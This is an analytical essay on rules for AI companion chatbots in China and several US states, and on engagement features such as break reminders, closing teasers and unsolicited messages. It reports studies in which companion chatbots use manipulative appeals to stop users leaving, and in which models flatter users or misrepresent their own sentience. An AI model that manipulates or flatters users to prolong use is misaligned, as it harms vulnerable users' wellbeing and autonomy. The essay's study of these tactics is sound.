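China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require break reminders for adults as well as children. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

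The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would have required companies to remind users to pause, by a pop-up or similar means, once they had used the service continuously for more than two hours. The final text keeps the two-hour interval but drops the requirement to suggest a pause. According to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies must remind users for every two hours of continuous use to pay attention to how long they have been using the service. They may put the reminder in a pop-up or in the conversation itself.

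(Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation it stands in a separate sentence without that condition. What signs of dependence trigger is a different message, saying that the content comes from an AI.)

Companies must also give users an easy way to leave and may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. For a large company, an order to stop the service would matter far more than the fines, which are trivial.

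The reminder was probably a minor concern for Chinese companies. The rules also forbid them to cater to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users in March, and the rival app Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down their user-built characters around the July deadline. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app.

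### Which came first

| Date | Feature or law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces its notice | Asks users after an hour whether they want to go on |
| 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT's break reminders | Suggest a break in long sessions |
| 15 August 2025 | Claude's conversation-ending ability | Lets the model close abusive chats |
| 13 October 2025 | California's SB 243 signed | Requires a break reminder every three hours for known minors from January 2026 |
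| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces its teen ban | Caps, then ends, open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's companion law takes effect | Requires an AI notice every three hours, without a break reminder |
| 31 March 2026 | Oregon's SB 1546 enacted | Requires a break reminder every three hours for minors from January 2027 |
| 10 April 2026 | China's final rules issued | Require a reminder of time spent every two hours from July 2026 |
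| 9 July 2026 | Claude's break reminders | Appear only for users who set them |
| 16 July 2026 | ChatGPT's more frequent teen reminders | Appear after 90 minutes of activity within three hours |
| 10 September 2026 | California's SB 1119 signed | Requires default time caps for children from July 2027 |

Character.AI promised its notice about a year before California passed SB 243, and OpenAI launched its reminders ten weeks before. This timing doesn't prove that the companies acted voluntarily. The death of Sewell Setzer partly inspired California's bill, according to StateScoop, and Character.AI announced its notice on the day his family sued. The same event contributed to both the notice and the law. Even if Character.AI acted only under pressure, its notice would have come first, because a company can announce a feature faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

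Companies can also read bills before they pass. By early July 2025, SB 243 already included a notice every three hours for all users, so OpenAI had reason to expect that it would soon have to interrupt long sessions in some way. If it foresaw the final rule, launching break reminders in August meant interrupting sessions with known minors only five months earlier than required. An early feature may also influence the law, since lawmakers find it easier to require something that a large company already does, and rivals then have to catch up.

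None of these American laws requires break reminders for adults, so they set no date after which OpenAI would have to accept the resulting loss of use. That makes ChatGPT's reminders for adults better evidence of the company's motives than its reminders for teenagers. OpenAI may still have added them to protect itself, since a company can point to its reminders in court whether or not a statute required them. The Associated Press reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

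Claude's break reminders came after California's SB 243 but don't look like an attempt to comply with it. The law requires reminders to be on by default, and Claude's are off until a user sets them.

### What companies have said about the bills

A company that wants to protect users but fears losing them to rivals should welcome a law that applies to all of them. Its position on a bill could therefore be better evidence of its motives than a pop-up reminder in its product. But much of the documented opposition comes from trade associations, so it is hard to know what each member wanted.

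TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the July version of SB 243, which included the rule against encouraging more use. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills that year, according to an advocacy group cited in The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. That figure covers many bills and doesn't show that lobbying removed the rule.

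A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers changed duties it considered too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall too heavily on startups. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC criticised the "vague language" of New York's October law, and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment. None of these objections is specifically about break reminders, which are probably among the cheapest duties in these bills to comply with.

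### Could compulsory reminders hurt lonely users?

Repeated reminders may be useless or even upsetting for isolated people. Many users already know that they are talking to a machine. Just Security describes people in China mourning chatbot characters modelled on dead relatives or partners. Someone who builds such a character knows it is a machine, and being told so every few hours may only repeat a painful fact. Just Security also cites research in which brief chatbot exchanges eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults, so a break could take away some comfort without replacing it.

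This evidence is indirect. The people in China were upset about losing their characters, which is much worse than reading a reminder, and brief exchanges wouldn't trigger a message that appears after two or three hours. The OpenAI and MIT trial also found a link between heavy use and loneliness. Whatever its cause, that link is a reason not to assume that uninterrupted hours with a chatbot are good for a lonely person.

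The wording of a reminder probably matters more than the interruption. A provider can tell users that it is late and the conversation will still be there tomorrow without mentioning that the chatbot is an AI. New York requires only the AI notice, which is the part that might hurt, while California requires the AI notice and a break reminder in the same notification. China's two-hour reminder is the gentlest, since it only has to mention the time and can appear within the conversation. But China also requires the AI notice for users who seem dependent on the chatbot, who may be the most likely to find it painful.

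I worry more that a weak duty may reassure parents too much. Lori and Avery Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Colorado lawmakers that their bill created a "false sense of safety", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). They were criticising the whole bill, but the point applies to break reminders too. A parent who hears that California requires reminders may not realise that a child can chat for almost three hours before seeing one and then carry on. Trials of similar prompts suggest that most children would carry on.

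SB 243 won't provide much evidence on whether break reminders work, because the annual reports that companies must file from July 2027 won't show how many children saw a reminder or how many stopped. The reports cover crisis referrals and procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and the law limits them to the information it lists.

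## Chatbot features that keep people talking

Under California's SB 243, a company can show a teenager a break reminder every three hours and still design its chatbot to prolong the conversation between reminders. A break reminder therefore doesn't show whether the developer wants people to chat less. Suppose 100 people are chatting, and a reminder after an hour persuades five of them to leave 20 minutes earlier than they would have, which removes 100 minutes of use. If the chatbot also ends its replies with offers that lengthen each person's chat by three minutes, the offers add 300 minutes. Together, the two features increase use by 200 minutes, even though the reminder alone reduces it.

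### Appeals to stay when a user says goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of users in three apps said goodbye to the chatbot, and that they were more likely to do so after a longer conversation.

The researchers then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, sent a goodbye from a prepared list (such as "I think I'll log off now") and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the replies independently, and the analysis includes only those on which they agreed.

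PolyBuzz answered 59% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, never did.

Across all six apps, these tactics appeared in 374 of 1,200 farewells, or 31%. The abstract of the October 2025 version gives 37% for the same 1,200 farewells, but 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The closing discussion uses "nearly half", which doesn't match either figure. An event page for a talk by De Freitas, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives "over one-third".

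Character.AI had announced its hourly notice well before this study appeared, yet its characters pressed about one in four people to stay when they tried to leave after a few minutes.

This doesn't prove that Character.AI wanted its characters to make these appeals. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the appeals come from developers' instructions, training that rewards longer chats, or an unplanned side effect. Language models learn from fiction and private messages, in which people often protest when someone leaves. Users also write many of Character.AI's characters. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such appeals. Now that the study is public, companies know about the appeals, and their response is better evidence of motive than the appeals themselves, as with Claude's bedtime remarks.

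### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then told each person to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals copied from the real apps, and the person could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The exchange ended with either one of the same appeals or a plain sign-off. The last column of the table shows their ratings.

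| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the six apps | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| The chatbot demands an answer first | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
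| The chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| The chatbot ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.)

The promise of "one more thing", which the researchers call a fear-of-missing-out appeal, kept people longest. People who saw it sent about 16 times as many messages as the neutral group and stayed 82 seconds longer. The abstract's "up to 14x" seems to be the increase in messages over the neutral group. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the appeal worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

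In the researchers' analysis of participants' ratings of their feelings, curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained part of the extra messages after every appeal. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers also read 250 conversations with replies to an appeal. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. 43% of people answered politely, and some of them reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Others were rude. One person asked whether Jessie was threatening them. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

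The experiment was artificial in that participants left because the researchers told them to. They also had no history with Jessie. Real users might be more vulnerable to a character they have known for months, or they might be so used to its pleading that they ignore it.

In the last column's ratings, begging and grabbing raised people's intention to stop using the app by more than 20 points, while the "one more thing" teaser made no significant difference. If people act as they say they would, a company that cares only about profit should remove the begging and keep the teaser. L, as defined in the first section, is probably negative for removing the begging and positive for removing the teaser, so only removing the teaser would be much evidence of concern for users.

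People may resist manipulation better when they notice it. The HBS page reports that curiosity is less likely to keep users in the chat when they perceive manipulative intent. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, cites research in which people who identified a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

The effect on total use is probably small. The 82 seconds are close to the 1.5 minutes a day that TikTok's 60-minute prompt cut from teenagers' use, but only about a quarter of Character.AI's replies to goodbyes contained any appeal, and most appeals were weaker than "one more thing". If Character.AI used the same mix of appeals as the apps did overall, they would add an average of roughly ten seconds per goodbye, and most people don't say goodbye. A few extra seconds also don't make someone a long-term user. In *A Longitudinal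 Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, only 6 of the 65 chatbot users who answered the follow-up survey were still chatting four weeks after the study.

### Offers and teasers at the end of replies

A chatbot can end every reply with a reason to send another message, not just when the user says goodbye. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes ChatGPT giving a full answer, then hinting that quite a few famous people had had heart valve surgery. The writer lost half an hour reading about celebrities.

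In a piece on longform.social, a columnist describes taking a break from ChatGPT, partly because its replies kept ending with questions that began "Would you like…". When the columnist returned, the questions had become suggestions, including an offer to reveal the "one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". The columnist's break suggests that a habit that lengthens sessions may sometimes reduce retention.

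According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The company didn't say how common such phrases had been or how much the update reduced them. Thirteen days earlier, it had announced that the same model would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt the flow of conversation. OpenAI may have meant needless refusals, but a model trained to avoid dead ends could also learn to end every reply with an invitation to continue.

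Closing offers may be intended to help users rather than prolong conversations. People often don't know what a chatbot can do next, and an offer lets it keep the first answer short. Suppose 1,000 people each ask ChatGPT a question, and 100 of them want an extra 150 words of detail. If every answer includes the detail, 900 people get words they don't need. If ChatGPT offers it instead, 100 people send one more message, but the other 900 save time because their answers are shorter.

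Users can judge the value of a useful offer before accepting it, but they can't do this with a teaser. When a chatbot offers a simple vinaigrette recipe for tonight's salad, people know exactly what they would get. The reply about the tax deduction leaves out the one fact that would show whether it is worth asking about. If most owners do miss the deduction, the reply should have explained it without waiting to be asked.

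Measurements of chatbots' attempts to prolong conversations are less specific than the complaints about them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench, a 2025 test of manipulative behaviour, found such behaviour in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, but that figure also includes other behaviours such as flattery. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for "engagement hooks", which it defines as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and warmth out of proportion to the request.

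Huang and colleagues built 969 opening messages from real ones in the WildChat collection, keeping those that had drawn a problematic reply and rewriting others to make such replies more likely. They sent the messages to 26 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged each reply against up to nine requirements, one of which bans engagement hooks. Grok 4.7 broke 13.8% of the requirements it was checked on, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Judge models from OpenAI and Google ranked the 26 models in almost the same order, so using a Claude model as judge probably didn't distort the ranking much.

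These rates combine all nine requirements, and hooks weren't among the three most common violations, which were failing to disclose that the model is an AI, acting as a replacement for human relationships, and flattery. The rates also overstate how often models break the requirements in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages likely to lead to violations.

Testing only a model's first reply can miss what happens later in a session. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had none of the features that keep people talking, but a later reply did. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th, and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in these conversations.

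Emotional replies may prolong a session more than teasers do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analysed the chats of people who reported psychological harm, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both invite such replies and stay longer. But if the replies cause some of the extra length, a pop-up that leaves them unchanged addresses only a small part of the problem.

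### Messages the chatbot sends first

Some chatbots also message people who have already left the conversation. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, based on leaked training guidelines, that Meta was preparing chatbots to send unprompted messages on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Users create these chatbots with Meta's AI Studio tool. In an example retold in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a film-themed character offers recommendations for the user's next movie night. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing such messages.

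Meta let a chatbot send a follow-up message only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and then only once, according to The Decoder. TechCentral.ie adds that the user must have started the conversation. Starting a conversation isn't the same as asking to be contacted later, though. The five-message minimum spares people who tried a chatbot briefly, but someone who sent 200 messages last week and has just decided to stop could still get a follow-up.

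Meta's project to have chatbots send unsolicited messages aimed to increase re-engagement and retention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). A company could combine such messages with break reminders and lose little usage, since a message can start a new session after a reminder shortens the last one.

ChatGPT Pulse is a milder case. OpenAI launched it on 25 September 2025, less than two months after its break reminders. Each night ChatGPT researched topics based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and in the morning it presented the results as a set of cards. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that there were five to ten cards a day and called them possibly an excuse to begin a conversation.

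*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Pulse as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". The design partly supports this. The cards ran out, and a closing screen told users that was all for today, giving them a stopping point that an endless feed lacks. But the same screen previewed the next day's topics and asked what else the user would like to see. Pulse probably did little to lengthen a session, but it gave people a reason to open ChatGPT every day, and OpenAI says it tracks daily return.

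Pulse was available only to Pro users who had ChatGPT's memory switched on, and they could turn Pulse off in the settings. It had no access to Gmail or Google Calendar until the user allowed it.

OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse and move its daily updates into scheduled tasks, which give users more control because they have to ask for them. On its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI says proactive features work best when users can steer them. It also cites "strong engagement" with tasks, so it had a commercial reason for the change too.

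### Comparing the start, middle and end of a session

A fairer test of a company's motive would compare what the same product does when people arrive, while they chat and when they try to leave.

| Part of the session | What can prolong use | What can shorten it | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Messages the chatbot sends first | A pause or quiet hours reminder before the chat opens | How many people received each, and how many then chatted |
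| Middle | Teasers, flattery, romantic replies | Complete answers, break reminders | A random sample of conversations, and how often reminders appeared |
| End | Appeals to stay | A plain goodbye, a button that closes the chat | Replies to goodbyes, and how long people stayed after them |

Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT, launched Pulse, made the default personality more conversational and cut back on teasers. It also added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. These changes need to be compared because someone could pick just one and argue that OpenAI was trying to keep people talking, or that it was trying to protect them.

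A sincere company can still get mixed results across a session. The team that writes the break reminder may never speak to the one that tunes the model's tone, and training can produce behavior neither team wanted, as it probably did with Claude's remarks about sleep. The comparison measures what the product does as a whole, which matters more to users than what each team intended.

Whether a company keeps a change after release is also informative, because by then it knows how much the change reduced use. Suppose a developer removes teasers and the average chat falls from 12 messages to 11. Leaving them out for a year while a rival gains users would show that the developer accepted the loss, whereas restoring them within a month would suggest that it found the loss too large. TikTok planned in advance to reconsider its time prompt if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

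Usage figures alone could be misleading. Messages per chat may fall because the answers improved, and a developer may restore closing offers because people missed them. To find out whether a change benefits users, the developer could keep the old version for a random 1% of users and ask people in both groups the next day whether they were glad they had kept chatting. Comparing the groups would also show whether a fall in use came from the change or from something unrelated, such as school holidays.

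Outsiders can already do some of this by sending goodbyes to any app, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and by putting the same questions to successive ChatGPT models to see whether the teasers have returned. In its release notes up to August 2026, OpenAI last mentioned teasers in March.

*Worth the Wait?* (2026) used public logs of 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots, to measure how slow answers affect use. When the first answer was about 2.7 times slower, the share of visitors who asked a second question was roughly 2 percentage points lower, but there was no clear change in how many came back within a week. The same method could show whether teasers lead to more questions, more return visits or both.

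Public chat logs come from people who use research sites and don't include the pop-ups and notifications that ChatGPT or Character.AI shows its users, so outsiders depend on the companies for that data. The most useful release would be the results of the randomised tests that companies already run, with the dates of each change and the number of people who saw it. A company could release all of this as totals, without publishing anyone's conversations.
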